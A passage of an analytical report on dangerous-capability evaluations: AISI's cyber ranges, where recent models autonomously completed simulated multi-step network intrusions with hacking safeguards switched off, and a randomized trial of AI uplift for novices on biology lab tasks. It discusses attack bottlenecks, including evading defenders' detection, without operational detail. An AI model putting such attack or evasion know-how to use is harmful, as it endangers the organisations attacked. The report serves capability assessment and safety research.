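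A good test of whether total hours predict completion would need many pathways of different lengths, timed with people and repeated with the same AI. AISI's ranges don't provide that. In May AISI had only two, so it left them out of its time horizons. The results show that the completion rate for one 20-hour pathway can vary widely between models released within a few months of each other, but not how much of the variation between pathways human hours would explain.

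### Newer results, up to December 2026

By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at a better-defended network, AISI's hardest range so far, while two newer OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

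AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to simulate the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger protections than "The Last Ones", and AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it for models to find, as it had in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the run counts.

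| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That is the AI's running time, so an assessor can't compare it with a time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. The five months that AISI spent building the range is not an estimate of the human work needed to attack it either. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticizes coverage that set the building time beside the running time, since that compares building a test with passing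 it.

The jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 is hard to explain by steady growth in time horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, about four months before GPT-6.2 Astra. Recent estimates put the doubling time at 3.6 to 4.7 months, so horizons would have roughly doubled between the two releases. In the half-life model, doubling the horizon raises a 20% chance of finishing to 45%, and an AI with a 45% chance would almost never succeed in all 12 attempts.

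A bottleneck that the Astra models got past would explain this better. Zorz says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. If part of Zero Energy requires such research, GPT-5.6 Sol would have got stuck there, and its strength at everything else would have made little difference. But Thesis9 notes AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures could also reflect the time and token limits.

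### What the simulated attacks left out

No human or AI defenders watched the network and responded in any of these tests. "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" also lacked many common security tools, and AISI didn't penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy did have automated protections. Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then stopped the attack, an AI that otherwise finished 60% of its runs would finish only about 12%. Avoiding detection could be the bottleneck in an attack on a well-defended company, but we can't tell from runs without defenders.

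Breaking into the network could be another bottleneck. The two earlier ranges start after the attacker has gained access. Zero Energy was supposed to be stricter, but a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. According to Thesis9, the models had no login details but in effect started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately, which should show whether breaking in or moving around afterward is harder.

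Other conditions made the tests easier or harder in ways that are hard to weigh. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking, so its results don't describe the public versions. The simulated network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. Zorz notes that better tools, larger budgets or a person guiding the AI could improve the results. AISI considers its findings a lower bound on what the models can do.

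AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In the eight-step example, a person does step F and might also review the AI's work. If a person could get the AI past step D, its chance of finishing would rise from 5% to over 90%. Runs in which the AI works alone are therefore better evidence about fully automated attacks than about pathways where people and AI work together.

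### Novices in a laboratory

The best comparison between single tasks and a whole sequence in biology comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks in summer 2025. Three of the tasks formed the core of the sequence. About half the participants could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

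| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

More than half of each group completed the cell culture task, but only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed all three tasks. That is about 8% of those who succeeded at cell culture with AI and 12% of those who succeeded without it. If people had succeeded at the other two tasks as often as at cell culture, and success at each had been independent, about 33% of the group with AI and 17% of the group without it would have completed all three. The other two tasks were clearly the obstacle, although every participant had the same number of hours available.

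Specialists and people with a strong record of prediction forecast rates well above the actual ones. Hong and colleagues had also expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, but success was much higher than they had anticipated. The other two core tasks were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. Experts therefore misjudged where the difficulty lay in a sequence of just three tasks, which is worrying because expert judgment is one of the main tools for finding bottlenecks.

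AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, the task where help mattered least for completing all three. People with AI finished it about six days earlier on average. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But if only about one in ten people who pass cell culture also complete the other two tasks, raising its success rate from 55% to 69% raises the rate for all three by only about 1.4 percentage points.

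The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference to the whole sequence. With so few completions, the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. A statistical model pooling all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

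AI appeared to help more with partial progress than with completing tasks. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Scoring people by the number of stages they completed would have shown a consistent advantage for AI that didn't appear in the final results. The average number of steps completed on a cyber range can mislead in the same way, because an AI that always completes 31 of 32 steps scores very high without ever completing the attack.

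The completion rates, though low, may overstate how often people would complete a real pathway. Participants did the three tasks separately, without using the result of one in the next, so a flaw that the test for one task missed couldn't affect the others. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Any of the omitted steps could have been a bottleneck.
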